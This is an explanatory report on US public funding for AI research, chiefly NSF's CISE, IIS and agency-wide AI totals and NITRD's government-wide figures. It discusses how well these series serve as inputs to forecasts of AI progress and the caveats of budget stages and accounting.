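# Public research funding for artificial intelligence as an input to forecasts of AI progress

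## What public AI research funding is and why forecasters track it

Public research funding for artificial intelligence (AI) is the money governments spend to gain new knowledge about AI or to find new uses for it. In the United States, much of it goes to universities as grants from the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for a large part of the country's academic research outside medicine. Governments publish these sums with their yearly budgets. Some forecasters of AI progress use them to measure the effort going into the field, assuming that more effort brings faster progress. How well this works depends on what a given figure covers and how much research it leaves out.

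### What counts

Statisticians reserve the term research and experimental development (R&D) for creative work that yields new knowledge or new applications. The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* distinguishes this work from the use of standard AI tools in familiar settings. Under this definition, public AI R&D funding includes grants to university groups, research staff at government laboratories, defence agencies' research programmes, and public computing facilities for scientists. One such facility is the National AI Research Resource, which NSF (2023) describes as a way to open AI research to people who cannot afford large amounts of computing. A tax office's purchase of a chatbot is procurement, and a subsidy for a chip factory is industrial policy, though newspapers may report either as AI spending.

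The OECD's category is still broad. It includes projects that use existing AI tools to do something new in another field, such as medicine. These projects may add nothing to AI itself, so a forecaster of AI capabilities would want to exclude them.

Defence spending is hard to classify because the same department funds mathematics and buys weapons. For a question about Pentagon AI research contracts in 2020, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, counted only contracts that the data service Bloomberg Government had placed in its AI and machine-learning market and that carried a product code for research and development.

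Without such a rule, the totals can be badly wrong. *Funding of AI Research* (2017), by AI Impacts, a group that gathers data for AI forecasting, lists NSF's budget lines alongside announcements from national governments. One is a reported Pentagon plan to request $12–15 billion for AI weapon technology in 2017, about 60 to 70 times what NSF requested that year for its main AI division. That could cover research, prototypes or purchases. The Chinese figure is a target for the size of a market. The Japanese figure, ¥26 trillion, is for a five-year plan for science and technology in general. Only South Korea's trillion won, part of it for a research centre, looks much like AI research funding, and AI Impacts gives no breakdown of it.

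### One grant, from request to last payment

Even a figure that covers the right activity can come from any of several stages in a budget process that takes years. The Office of Management and Budget's *Budget Concepts* (2026) divides the US process into three phases: the President's proposal, action by Congress, and the execution of the laws Congress passes. Fiscal year (FY) 2027 runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027. The table tracks an invented three-year NSF grant of $600,000 from that year's budget. The dates after April 2026 are illustrative.

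| Date | What happens | Budget term | Amount for this grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The President asks Congress for NSF's FY2027 money | Request | None yet; the request covers whole programmes |
| January 2027 | Congress passes NSF's appropriation, three months late | Enacted | None yet |
| July 2027 | NSF signs the award | Obligation | $600,000 |
| September 2027 | The university draws its first payment | Outlay | $10,000 |
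| Early 2028 | NSF reports its FY2027 spending in the FY2029 request | Actual | $600,000 |
| FY2028 to FY2030 | The university draws money as the work proceeds | Outlays | $570,000 |
| November 2030 (FY2031) | The university draws the last payment | Outlay | $20,000 |

Congress votes on budget authority, which the Office of Management and Budget describes as the legal power to take on obligations that will lead to payments, and not on the payments themselves. The most common form of budget authority is an appropriation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) defines an appropriation as an amount that agencies may obligate during a stated period, so no cash is set aside. The obligation is the legal commitment, here the signed award. The outlay is the payment that settles it, and each year's outlays include payments on commitments from earlier years (Office of Management and Budget, 2026).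 If Congress had given NSF this money for one year only, NSF could sign no new awards with it after 30 September 2027, but it could keep paying for existing ones for five more fiscal years, until 30 September 2032.

So the same grant adds $600,000 to FY2027 in a series of obligations and $10,000 in a series of outlays. Outlays are better for working out when the laboratory hired its students. Requests give early warning, but Congress may refuse them. It is easy to mix these stages in one series. AI Impacts describes a steady rise in its table of NSF funding from 2009 to 2017, but only the figures up to 2015 are actuals. The 2016 figure is an estimate and the 2017 figure is a request, so the last increase in the division's money, about 6 per cent, was still a proposal.

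Press announcements can also combine public and company money in a single figure. For example, *NSF invests $100 million in new U.S. AI research institutes* (Buntz, 2025) gives a headline total that includes money from Capital One and Intel as well as NSF.

### From money to capability

The argument for using public research funding in a forecast is that it pays for researchers, students and computers, that these produce new methods, and that the methods make AI systems more capable.

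The first step, from funding to research, is the safest. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, found that about 76 per cent of all US government grants between 2017 and May 2023, across all fields, went to academic recipients and about 9 per cent to industry. Grant money therefore pays mostly for university research, but the amount of research it buys is not fixed. If good researchers are scarce, part of any increase in funding will go to higher pay for the same people.

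The usual evidence for the second step is a list of successes. In *A Change Agent for the Change Agents*, NSF traces tools like ChatGPT back to early research it funded on neural networks and stochastic modelling. ITIF (2021), a technology-policy think tank, credits NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the defence research agency DARPA with AI innovations that later stimulated private research. Both claims are plausible, and enough to show that public money can lead to important methods. But they can't be used to estimate the yield per dollar, because a list of successes leaves out the grants that produced nothing. The NSF example also suggests a long delay, since the neural-network grants, if they mattered, came decades before the products.

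The third step requires someone to train a system with the new method, which takes computing power, data and engineers that a research grant may not cover. Methods also spread between countries and disciplines. Muehlhauser and Sinick (2014), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, count theoretical progress imported from other fields, such as statistics, as a separate input. A budget line for AI would not include spending on that work.

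Economists formalise the chain from funding to progress by adding past spending into a stock of knowledge that slowly goes out of date. This does not remove the chain's weak points, and historical evidence is still needed to establish whether changes in funding have in fact preceded changes in progress.

### Four things a funding figure may stand for

Forecasters can mean different things when they cite a funding total. Often they mean **research effort**, the amount of work under way, which would help forecast how fast new methods will appear. Measuring it requires funding figures that are adjusted for the cost of research and include all funders, since work paid for by companies counts just as much.

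Others care about **the supply of trained people**. For them, a grant that supports a doctoral student succeeds even if the project fails, because they are forecasting how many researchers will be available some years later. The OECD notes that in many countries more new AI PhDs go to industry than stay in universities, so companies will receive part of the return on public grants. Some of the money aimed at supply funds little research. NSF's *AI Impacts*, a factsheet unconnected with the group of that name, describes NSF programmes for school teaching and career pathways alongside its research investments.

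A funding total can also indicate a government's intent, which helps in forecasting policy, such as whether a new programme will follow or how hard one country means to compete with another. A budget request is better evidence of intent than an outlay because it records what the administration wanted before Congress changed it. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024) compared federal AI research spending with a $32 billion target from the National Security Commission on AI and found it far short. That gap is some evidence of political priorities but very little evidence about next year's models.

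The last is **the size of the field**, usually as a share of something larger. This was Muehlhauser and Sinick's interest, and they had a reason for preferring shares. Let Q be the true amount of research in a field and E the amount an indicator gives, with E = F × Q, so that F is the indicator's distortion. Comparing AI with computer science (CS) gives:

E(AI) / E(CS) = [Q(AI) / Q(CS)] × [F(AI) / F(CS)]

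If the indicator distorts the estimates for both fields in roughly the same way, the last factor is close to 1, and the ratio can be accurate even when both estimates are poor. A forecaster could start from such a share and a growth rate to project the field's future size.

The same algebra causes more trouble when comparing one year with another. For a public funding series, F is the public share of all research money. Leaving prices aside, the series tracks total effort only while that share stays constant. If total spending grows tenfold while the public share falls from a half to a tenth, public funding only doubles. This seems to be the most serious difficulty with using public money as a stand-in for effort, and better data on public funding would not fix it.

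### Who has used the figures, and why

Forecasters use the official series largely because they are regular, free and go back decades. AI Impacts compiled 21 years of funding for Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS), the NSF division that was long the usual home of AI grants, and calculated average growth of 9 per cent a year. Companies publish nothing comparable. The OECD notes that Alphabet reported $20 billion of R&D in 2018, but that figure covers the whole company. For US business as a whole, the OECD cites an official estimate of $9 billion for AI, out of more than $160 billion of software R&D, and calls the estimate conservative.

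Muehlhauser and Sinick looked at funding because they thought dollars, computing power and quality-adjusted researcher-years were more relevant measures of input than the calendar years forecasters sometimes use. Using any of these measures also requires knowing how much of that input past progress took, which they did not claim to know. They found that AI broadly made up about 10 per cent of computer science, with 106 of 1,360 journals, about a tenth of publications and six of 46 Turing Awards. One indicator, the number of organisations, gave 63 per cent, which they discounted but admitted was puzzling.

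Their funding estimate is shakier. NSF's computing directorate, known as CISE, had $636 million in 2011, of which $169 million went to its IIS division. IIS ran three programmes, of which Robust Intelligence was the closest to AI. Muehlhauser and Sinick assumed that each programme received a third of the division's money, which put Robust Intelligence at $56 million, or 9 per cent of the directorate's total. They said that the equal split was an assumption, that they had judged AI grants elsewhere in the directorate negligible only "at a glance", and that they had not looked into defence agencies or companies. The Future of Life Institute's slide presentation, *Where We're At*, gives the figure as approximately $56 million from NSF and omits these caveats, though it includes the sensible warning that most funding was private and "hard to tally".

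AI Impacts repeated the estimate and extended the NSF series. It said it collected such data because funding is an input to AI progress and so may help forecast it, and because investment shows how promising investors think AI is. It also said it wanted to examine how funding relates to progress, so it treated the relationship as an open question.

### The question on defence-funded papers

In 2021 a forecasting tournament on Foretell, a crowd-forecasting platform that CSET had set up, included a question about public funding. Forecasters had to predict, for each year from 2021 to 2024, what percentage of highly cited US papers on AI would have support from a Defense Department grant. The question survives as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of highly cited U.S. AI publications supported by …* (2021). Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) had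 already mentioned the size of Defense Department AI grants among the measures Foretell's members could forecast.

A paper counted as "highly cited" if it was in the top 10 per cent by number of citations, and as American if any of its authors belonged to a US-based institution. A CSET classifier identified which papers were about AI. In practice, cooperative agreements counted as grants.

For 2021, the crowd's central forecast was 5.34 per cent, with an 80 per cent range of about 3 to 10. The actual figure was 4.4 per cent, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The 48 forecasters gave a 21 per cent probability to the correct band, 4 to 5 per cent, and 23 per cent to the band above it. The forecast was respectable, though its distribution was wide. When the question closed in January 2022, the later years had not yet been resolved.

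Page and Aiken (2021), in *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship*, classed the percentage as a measure of "personnel", meaning the Pentagon's access to technical talent, so the forecast had little to do with AI progress. Page (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, compared the crowd with 17 experts from defence, industry and academia. The experts expected the share to keep falling, to 3.5 per cent in 2023, while the crowd expected it to hold at about 5.6 per cent. The 2021 result somewhat supports the experts, though one year is only weak evidence. The share could also fall without any decline in defence research, if the Pentagon funded as many good papers as before while everyone else published more.

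### The rival inputs

Besides public funding, forecasters can use training compute, private spending or researcher headcount as inputs. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model, so it is more directly tied to the finished system than a grant is. Private spending now includes the largest research budgets, but the usual series, such as Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence*, cover venture capital and similar deals and leave out companies' own R&D. Researcher headcount measures effort most directly, but forecasters have to infer it for companies from signs such as job advertisements. In *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing*, Page and Heston (2020) found that these advertisements rose steeply at five large technology firms from 2013 to 2019, while the firms' publication rate barely changed.

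In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. None concerned public funding. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, sorts them into economic indicators, publication counts, compute and benchmark scores. Among the 69 questions resolved by June 2023, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute and publications. Prieto doubted that some of the indicators had much bearing on AI, including the TOP500, a long-running public list of supercomputers that, as far as he knew, mostly run numerical simulations.

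## The National Science Foundation series: CISE, IIS and the agency's AI total

NSF publishes three series that forecasters could use to measure its AI funding. The first is the budget of CISE, its Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering. The second is the budget of IIS, which was a division of CISE and which AI Impacts and others used as their AI figure. The third is NSF's total AI spending across the agency, which includes spending outside CISE. For FY2025, NSF planned to spend $965.18 million on AI, more than the $932.72 million it planned for all of CISE, according to its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

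All three series come from NSF's annual budget requests to Congress. Each request usually reports actual spending from two years earlier, so a forecaster can build a run of actuals by taking that column from each one. The FY2026 and FY2027 requests break the run because the only earlier figures they give for AI and the directorates are from a "current plan", which is how NSF intended to divide the money Congress had provided.

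NSF's actual spending can differ from its plans by a few per cent. In FY2025, Congress appropriated $7,177 million for NSF's main research account, but NSF spent $7,413 million, probably because it still had money from earlier years to commit.

### CISE, the computing directorate

CISE funds research on most of computing, including algorithms, hardware, software engineering, cybersecurity, networks, robotics and quantum computers. It also pays for computing facilities that scientists in other fields use. In FY2024, NSF planned to spend $342.18 million of CISE's money on AI. NSF's *Summary Tables*, from the FY2026 request, list $989.35 million for CISE in FY2024 under NITRD, the government-wide count of computing research. That figure appears to include the directorate's whole budget, so planned AI spending was about 35 per cent of the total.

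The CISE series also excludes AI research that other directorates fund, and spending on some of the largest computers. NSF is building its Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a national research computing centre, with money from a separate construction account. The FY2027 request for the facility is $81.45 million, almost a quarter of the request for CISE.

The CISE budget series is useful mainly because it is long and continuous. NSF traces the directorate's work back four decades, and CISE still has its own line in the FY2027 request. Muehlhauser and Sinick gave its 2011 budget as $636 million. From then to the FY2024 plan, the budget grew by about 3.5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. That is slow for a period in which AI changed so much, and it suggests that CISE's budget follows the state of academic computing research as a whole and barely reflects a boom in one branch.

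For FY2027, the President asked for $346.27 million for CISE, 63 per cent below the FY2025 plan. Research would fall by 68 per cent but infrastructure by only 29 per cent, so computing facilities would account for more than a quarter of the directorate's budget, up from about 15 per cent. Forecasters measuring research effort should therefore use CISE's research line, which NSF gives as $744.37 million for FY2025 and $236.77 million in the FY2027 request.

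### IIS, the division that funded most AI grants

IIS was closer to AI, but it also funded other fields. NSF describes its subjects as AI, data management, assistive technologies and human-centred computing, which is the study of how people and computers work together. The IIS budget therefore included grants for database design as well as machine learning. If AI received a third of the division's money, as Muehlhauser and Sinick assumed, using the whole budget would overstate its AI funding threefold.

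IIS was also too narrow, because much AI research belonged to other parts of NSF:

- **Learning theory** is the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn and how much data it needs. It fits best under CISE's division for computing and communication foundations, which covered the mathematics of computing.
- **Robotics** had a joint programme run by CISE and the Directorate for Engineering. Engineering also has a division that covers robotics and control systems.
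- **Statistics** belongs with the mathematical sciences, in the Directorate for Mathematical and Physical Sciences.

NSF also spent large sums on AI outside IIS. In FY2021, the mathematical and physical sciences directorate spent $110.63 million on AI and Engineering spent $85.86 million, according to NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the FY2023 request. Some of this work was central to the field. In FY2020, NSF and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science, began funding two five-year projects on the mathematical and scientific foundations of deep learning, the method behind most current AI systems. NSF added more than a dozen smaller projects from FY2021.

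The non-AI research inside IIS may not offset the AI research outside it, even roughly, and the balance can shift from year to year. If NSF had moved robotics money from IIS to Engineering, the IIS series would have shown a fall in AI funding even though researchers were receiving the same amount.

Still, IIS has a long record. AI Impacts compiled 21 years of it, and the CISE chapters of later requests extend it. IIS grew by an average of 9 per cent a year in the AI Impacts series, compared with 3.5 per cent for CISE since 2011. The periods differ, so the gap does not show that AI outgrew the rest of computing, but a projection could vary widely depending on which series it uses.

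### The reorganisation of December 2025

On 15 December 2025, NSF announced that it was removing layers of management across the agency. In a January notice to computing researchers, NSF (2026) said that CISE had dropped its old divisions and now had six units. The Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure kept its name. The other five units are Computing and AI Foundations; Human-Centered Computing and Education; Software and Systems Foundations; Cyber, Physical and Intelligent Systems; and Center Scale and Testbeds.

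According to the notice, researchers would find their familiar programmes "in their logical location", but it did not list where each programme had gone.

An undated NSF web page about the same realignment still lists IIS and the other old divisions. The January notice is better evidence that IIS is no longer a division, because it comes from the directorate itself and describes the new structure in detail. The FY2027 budget request, published in April 2026, also drops IIS. It divides CISE's money into research, education and infrastructure, with no amounts for any of the new units.

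None of the new units is an obvious successor to IIS. Judging by their names, its subjects have gone to at least three of them: human-centred computing to one, intelligent systems to another, and some of the AI research to Computing and AI Foundations. That last unit seems to combine AI with general computing theory, which IIS did not fund, so it is probably a weaker match than its name suggests. If NSF publishes budgets for the new units, the total for these three would be closer to the old IIS budget than the figure for any one of them, though probably too large.

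The IIS series should therefore end with FY2025, the last full budget year before the change. Joining it to a new unit's budget would require at least one year with figures for both, to distinguish changes in funding from the effects of the reorganisation. The CISE series is less affected. NSF restated some FY2025 figures to match its new structure, but none of the adjustments it lists affects CISE.

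### The agency-wide AI total

Of the three series, only the AI total is meant to measure AI funding. NSF asks each directorate's programmes to support AI research, education and training, and access to data and computing. Recent budget requests present the total in a chapter on NSF-wide investments, while the FY2023 request put it under "Emerging Industries". The table combines figures from the FY2023 request with those in NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the corresponding chapter for FY2026.

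| AI funding by directorate ($ million) | FY2021 actual | FY2023 request | FY2024 plan | FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing (CISE) | 344.00 | 369.80 | 342.18 | 284.54 |
| Mathematical and physical sciences | 110.63 | 71.67 | 73.07 | 90.07 |
| Technology, innovation and partnerships | 86.79 | 101.55 | 72.23 | 72.23 |
| Engineering | 85.86 | 95.80 | 77.80 | 83.19 |
| Education | 29.04 | 50.00 | 35.00 | 35.00 |
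| Biology | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 50.00 |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 15.06 | 19.59 | 12.42 | 15.00 |
| Geosciences, including polar research | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 24.20 |
| Other offices | 9.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | **701.78** | **734.41** | **635.65** | **655.23** |

In FY2024, 46 per cent of the funding that NSF counts as AI fell outside CISE, its computing directorate, so a forecaster who looked only at CISE would have missed it.

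Some of that money does not advance AI. The education directorate pays for teaching people about AI and for using AI to teach, and the biology directorate funds work that applies existing AI methods to biological questions. Because the total includes such spending, the FY2026 request could raise it by 3 per cent while cutting CISE's part by $58 million, or 17 per cent. Biology and the geosciences would have gained $52 million between them. Someone forecasting the use of AI in science might welcome that change, but for a forecast of AI capabilities it looks more like a cut.

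**The National AI Research Institutes** show the same mixture on a smaller scale. NSF started the programme in FY2019 to set up research centres that bring together universities, companies and public agencies. It funded 14 institutes across FY2020 and FY2021, each with up to $20 million over five years. Spread evenly, that is at most $56 million a year, or about 8 per cent of the FY2021 total. Some of the institutes work on the foundations of machine learning and on trustworthy AI, others on education, chemistry or physics. The US Department of Agriculture paid in full for four more, on farming and food. That money is public AI funding but not part of NSF's budget, so the number of institutes is a poor guide to what NSF spends.

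**The National AI Research Resource** is a shared computing facility that NSF has run as a pilot. The FY2027 request would move it beyond that stage. NSF's AI chapters for FY2026 and FY2027 describe the project but give no amount for it. A forecaster interested in academic computing power would learn more from the number of processor hours the facility provides than from NSF's AI total.

NSF warns beneath its tables that the AI figures "may have overlap with other topics and programs". Its FY2026 request for CISE lists $361.57 million across six priority technologies (AI, advanced wireless, quantum information science, advanced manufacturing, microelectronics and biotechnology), but the request for the whole directorate appears to have been only $346.27 million. At least $15 million must therefore appear under more than one heading. With this overlap, adding the AI and quantum totals could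 count some money twice, and subtracting CISE's AI figure from its budget does not reliably give the amount for other technologies.

The AI total might be too high if NSF counts all of a mixed project as AI, but the overlap alone does not make it too high. The AI chapters do not explain how NSF divides such projects.

Comparisons over time are even less certain. From FY2021 to FY2024, the total fell by 9 per cent before inflation, but the FY2021 figure is an actual amount and the FY2024 figure is a planned one. Congress also gave NSF an extra $600 million in pandemic relief in FY2021, some of which may have gone to AI. The total then rose by 52 per cent in one year, from $635.65 million in the FY2024 plan to $965.18 million in the FY2025 plan. Over the same year, NSF's appropriation fell by about 3 per cent and CISE's budget by about 6 per cent.

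NSF may have moved money quickly from other subjects to AI, or it may have started counting more of its existing work as AI. The evidence suggests that recounting explains at least part of the increase. In FY2026, NSF made AI one of its "Frontier Initiatives", a label for priority fields that covers every type of funding and is meant to build on existing investments. The FY2025 figure comes from a request written after that change and lacks a full breakdown by directorate. The one part NSF does publish, for technology, innovation and partnerships, rose by $41 million, an eighth of the increase. Until NSF publishes the rest, it would be wrong to read the increase as 52 per cent more AI research.

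The choice of starting year can change the direction of the trend. NSF requested exactly $655.23 million for AI in both FY2026 and FY2027. In the FY2026 request, NSF described that sum as a 3 per cent increase over the FY2024 plan. In the FY2027 request, it was a 32 per cent cut from the FY2025 plan. The amounts for quantum information science and biotechnology are also identical in the two requests, so NSF seems to have carried the figures over. The second request therefore adds little evidence about the administration's plans for AI.

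### Requests and what Congress provides

The President's requests have been a poor guide to NSF's budget for years. For FY2026, the President asked for $3.9 billion and Congress provided $8.75 billion. That gap is the largest since at least FY2008, but large gaps are common. Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026) recorded that the House voted for the bill on 8 January 2026 and the Senate on 15 January.

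| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Enacted ($ million) | Enacted as a share of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6,653 | 7,767 | 117% |
| 2019 | 7,472 | 8,075 | 108% |
| 2020 | 7,066 | 8,354 | 118% |
| 2021 | 7,741 | 9,087 | 117% |
| 2022 | 10,169 | 8,863 | 87% |
| 2023 | 10,492 | 9,877 | 94% |
| 2024 | 11,355 | 9,060 | 80% |
| 2025 | 10,183 | 8,826 | 87% |
| 2026 | 3,903 | 8,750 | 224% |
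| 2027 | 3,963 | Undecided in November 2026 | |

The enacted figures, which come from NSF's FY2027 request, include emergency money such as FY2021 pandemic relief. The FY2027 row leaves out $900 million that the President requested separately for an Antarctic research ship.

Congress gave NSF more than presidents requested when they proposed cuts to its budget, and less than they requested when they proposed large increases. The previous year's appropriation is therefore a better forecast of the final figure than the request is. From FY2018 to FY2026, the request differed from the final figure by 19 per cent on average, compared with 5 per cent for the previous year's appropriation. From FY2010 to FY2026, the previous year's appropriation was closer in 14 of the 17 years.

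*Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) concludes that the appropriations committees never stopped defending NSF, even as it lost standing with the White House. The table mostly supports this conclusion, if defending NSF means protecting its existing budget. Congress was much less willing to fund the growth that presidents requested from FY2022 to FY2025.

The House bill for FY2027 is a harder case for Widder. On 13 May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 to give NSF $7 billion, 20 per cent less than in FY2026, according to the American Educational Research Association's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The University of Washington's *Report for House Commerce-Justice-Science Approps Bill Now Available* puts the research account at $6.44 billion, a decrease of $736 million. That figure understates the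 cut because the House would also move NSF's education programmes, which had a separate $938 million in FY2026, into the research account. With those programmes counted in both years, the decrease is about $1.67 billion, or 21 per cent.

In November, the Senate committee published a draft that would raise NSF's budget slightly, whereas the House bill would cut it by 20 per cent (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The Senate draft would give NSF about $8.83 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation dated 19 November. Congress had not agreed on a final amount by then, and the temporary law funding the government was due to expire on 11 December. Both bills would give NSF far more than the $3.96 billion the President requested, so his request for CISE would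 be a poor forecast of what the directorate will receive.

Congress appropriates money for NSF's research account as a whole, and NSF divides most of it among the directorates, so an appropriation does not determine how much CISE or AI will get. In April 2026, three months after Congress had passed the FY2026 budget, NSF still listed that year's figures for CISE and for AI as "TBD". If NSF kept roughly the FY2025 split, CISE would get about $920 million in FY2026, but the split may change. Stand Up for Science Foundation notes that the Senate committee has complained that the administration ignored earlier limits on cuts to individual directorates. The group also reports growing concern in Congress that agencies are not spending the money they have.

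Treating a budget request as actual funding would also distort forecasts of the supply of researchers. NSF estimated that its programmes would support 40,200 graduate students under the FY2025 plan and 13,000 under the FY2027 request. Using the second figure in a forecast would imply a drop of about two-thirds in supported students, even though both appropriations committees had rejected the budget behind it.

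### Choosing among the three

The choice should depend on what the forecaster wants to measure:

- **NSF's AI spending in a single year:** use the AI total, and give its stage and the date of the request it comes from. Do not calculate growth between FY2024 and FY2025 until NSF explains the jump.
- **Research most likely to improve AI itself:** use CISE's part of the AI total. It was $344.00 million in FY2021 and $342.18 million in FY2024, almost no change before inflation. It leaves out some relevant mathematics and robotics, but also most of the teaching and the applications in other sciences.
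- **A trend over decades:** use CISE, preferably its research line, and describe it as funding for computing research.
- **The history of AI grants up to FY2025:** IIS will do if the forecaster needs a long series closer to AI than CISE is. It should not be extended past that year.

For any year whose budget Congress has not settled, the last enacted budget is a better starting point than the request, which is evidence of what the President wants.

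## Totals for the whole US government

NSF is one of 22 federal departments and agencies that reported AI research funding for FY2024. The main total for all of them comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which gathers agencies' computing research budgets and reports them to Congress. In May 2026, NITRD put the government's AI research funding for FY2024 at $3.9 billion, up from its November 2024 figure of just under $3.0 billion for the same year.

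### How NITRD counts AI

NITRD sorts computing research into 12 categories, such as robotics, cybersecurity and large-scale data management. It had no category for AI until the FY2020 budget request. NITRD traces the change to Executive Order 13859, which called for a standard way of accounting for AI research across the government. Agencies now report two amounts:

- **Core AI** is money for programmes whose main subject is AI. It covers machine learning, general methods for machine vision, algorithms for language, and chips designed for neural networks.
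- **The AI crosscut** is the AI part of programmes whose main subject is something else, such as robots, data management or cybersecurity.

If an agency runs a $10 million robotics programme and judges 40 per cent of it to be AI research, it enters the full $10 million under robotics and $4 million in the AI crosscut. The government's AI total is core AI funding plus the crosscut, so it includes the $4 million. The total for all computing research already includes that money under robotics, so adding the crosscut would count it twice.

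Federal Budget IQ's *R&D in IT and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds $98 million for the National AI Research Institutes to the core AI figure in the FY2023 request, for a total of about $1.9 billion. This probably counts most of the institutes' money twice, because NITRD treats the institutes as part of agencies' AI spending. The AI slice in NITRD's budget charts covers only core AI.

### Which agencies spend the money

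The latest figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026). The council is the White House body that coordinates science policy, and the supplement is NITRD's annual report. In the table, FY2024 is actual funding, FY2025 is an estimate based on what Congress enacted, and FY2026 is the President's proposal.

| AI research ($ million) | FY2024 core | FY2024 crosscut | FY2024 total | FY2025 total | FY2026 total |
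|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 290.3 | 979.8 | 1,270.1 | 1,264.9 | 748.2 |
| Other health agencies | 122.2 | 112.3 | 234.5 | 208.1 | 86.5 |
| NSF | 550.0 | 274.9 | 824.9 | 890.1 | 516.7 |
| DARPA | 322.3 | 0.0 | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
| Other defence research | 359.4 | 123.9 | 483.3 | 530.6 | 394.3 |
| Energy, including nuclear weapons | 351.6 | 115.9 | 467.5 | 645.7 | 530.9 |
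| All others | 241.2 | 67.5 | 308.7 | 328.0 | 304.4 |
| **Total** | **2,237.0** | **1,674.3** | **3,911.3** | **4,191.3** | **2,822.8** |

The FY2025 total consists of $2,357.4 million in core AI and $1,833.9 million in the crosscut. For FY2026, the President proposed $1,834.0 million for core AI and $988.8 million for the crosscut.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, supply about a third of the FY2024 total. More than three-quarters of NIH's AI money is crosscut, and over half of that ($535.2 million) comes from programmes for managing and analysing large data sets. The previous NITRD report, *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (National Science and Technology Council, 2024), lists NIH's new priorities in this category as medical imaging, digital pathology and making data platforms work together. Some of this work may require new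 AI methods, but much of it probably applies existing ones, so core AI is a better starting point than the total for a forecast of capabilities. NIH's share of core AI is only 13 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for NSF and 30 per cent for defence.

NIH also seems to calculate its crosscut by formula. In the May 2026 report, AI makes up 40.3 per cent of NIH's data category in FY2024, in FY2025 and in the FY2026 proposal. The share is 30.5 per cent in all three years of the November 2024 report, and 17.8 per cent in all three years of the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022). NIH presumably estimates the share once per report and applies it to every year. If so, the crosscut within one report follows NIH's computing budget and does not show whether its research is shifting towards AI. Such a shift would appear only as a jump between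 reports, and nobody could distinguish it from a change in method.

The government total rose by 7 per cent from FY2024 to FY2025, and the Department of Energy accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase. Funding for core AI in defence research outside DARPA also rose, by $70.5 million, but it would have fallen without $100 million of supplemental funding in FY2025, which came from outside the regular annual appropriations.

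The FY2026 proposal is 33 per cent below the FY2025 estimate. The National Science and Technology Council attributes the reductions across computing research to agencies' search for savings and their tendency to spend more than they request in priority fields. There is some support for the second explanation, since the FY2025 request was $3,316.1 million, a fifth less than the later estimate.

Still, the President's proposed cuts to whole agencies explain more of the fall. He proposed cutting funding for NIH's computing research by 41 per cent, and NIH's AI figure falls by the same percentage. NSF's computing research funding would fall by 57 per cent and its AI funding by 42 per cent. Congress had rejected the NSF cuts four months before the report came out.

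The proposal favoured research directly on AI by cutting core AI less (22 per cent) than the crosscut (46 per cent). DARPA is an exception, because its AI funding would fall by a quarter while its microelectronics research would grow by $270 million.

### Why the FY2024 figure grew by $934 million

The FY2024 total in the November 2024 report was $2,977.5 million, based on the budget Congress had enacted. The actual figure, reported eighteen months later, was $3,911.3 million.

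| FY2024 AI research ($ million) | November 2024 report | May 2026 report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, including nuclear weapons | 211.3 | 467.5 | +256.2 |
| NSF | 602.6 | 824.9 | +222.3 |
| National Institutes of Health | 1,060.2 | 1,270.1 | +209.9 |
| Other health agencies | 101.9 | 234.5 | +132.6 |
| Defence, including DARPA | 714.5 | 805.6 | +91.1 |
| All others | 287.0 | 308.7 | +21.7 |
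| **Total** | **2,977.5** | **3,911.3** | **+933.8** |

Defence coverage explains none of the increase, because both reports include the defence agencies. The AI total first included them in the 2022 report, which puts the FY2023 request at $2,647.3 million with defence and $1,844.2 million without. Comparing an older, non-defence total with a newer one therefore shows about $800 million of growth that is only a change in coverage. The early defence figures are also incomplete, with the Army's entry at zero for FY2021 and $75.3 million for FY2022.

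**Supplemental funding** explains at least $78 million. The 2024 report listed this money separately, while the May 2026 report includes it in the totals. Within core AI, the 2026 report identifies $47.5 million at the Food and Drug Administration and $30.8 million at NSF. It doesn't give the supplemental part of the crosscut, but the amounts it lists for other categories imply that this part is at most about $76 million. The 2024 report listed the same $47.5 million for the Food and Drug Administration a year earlier, in FY2023, so either the agency used the money a year later or somebody entered it under the wrong year.

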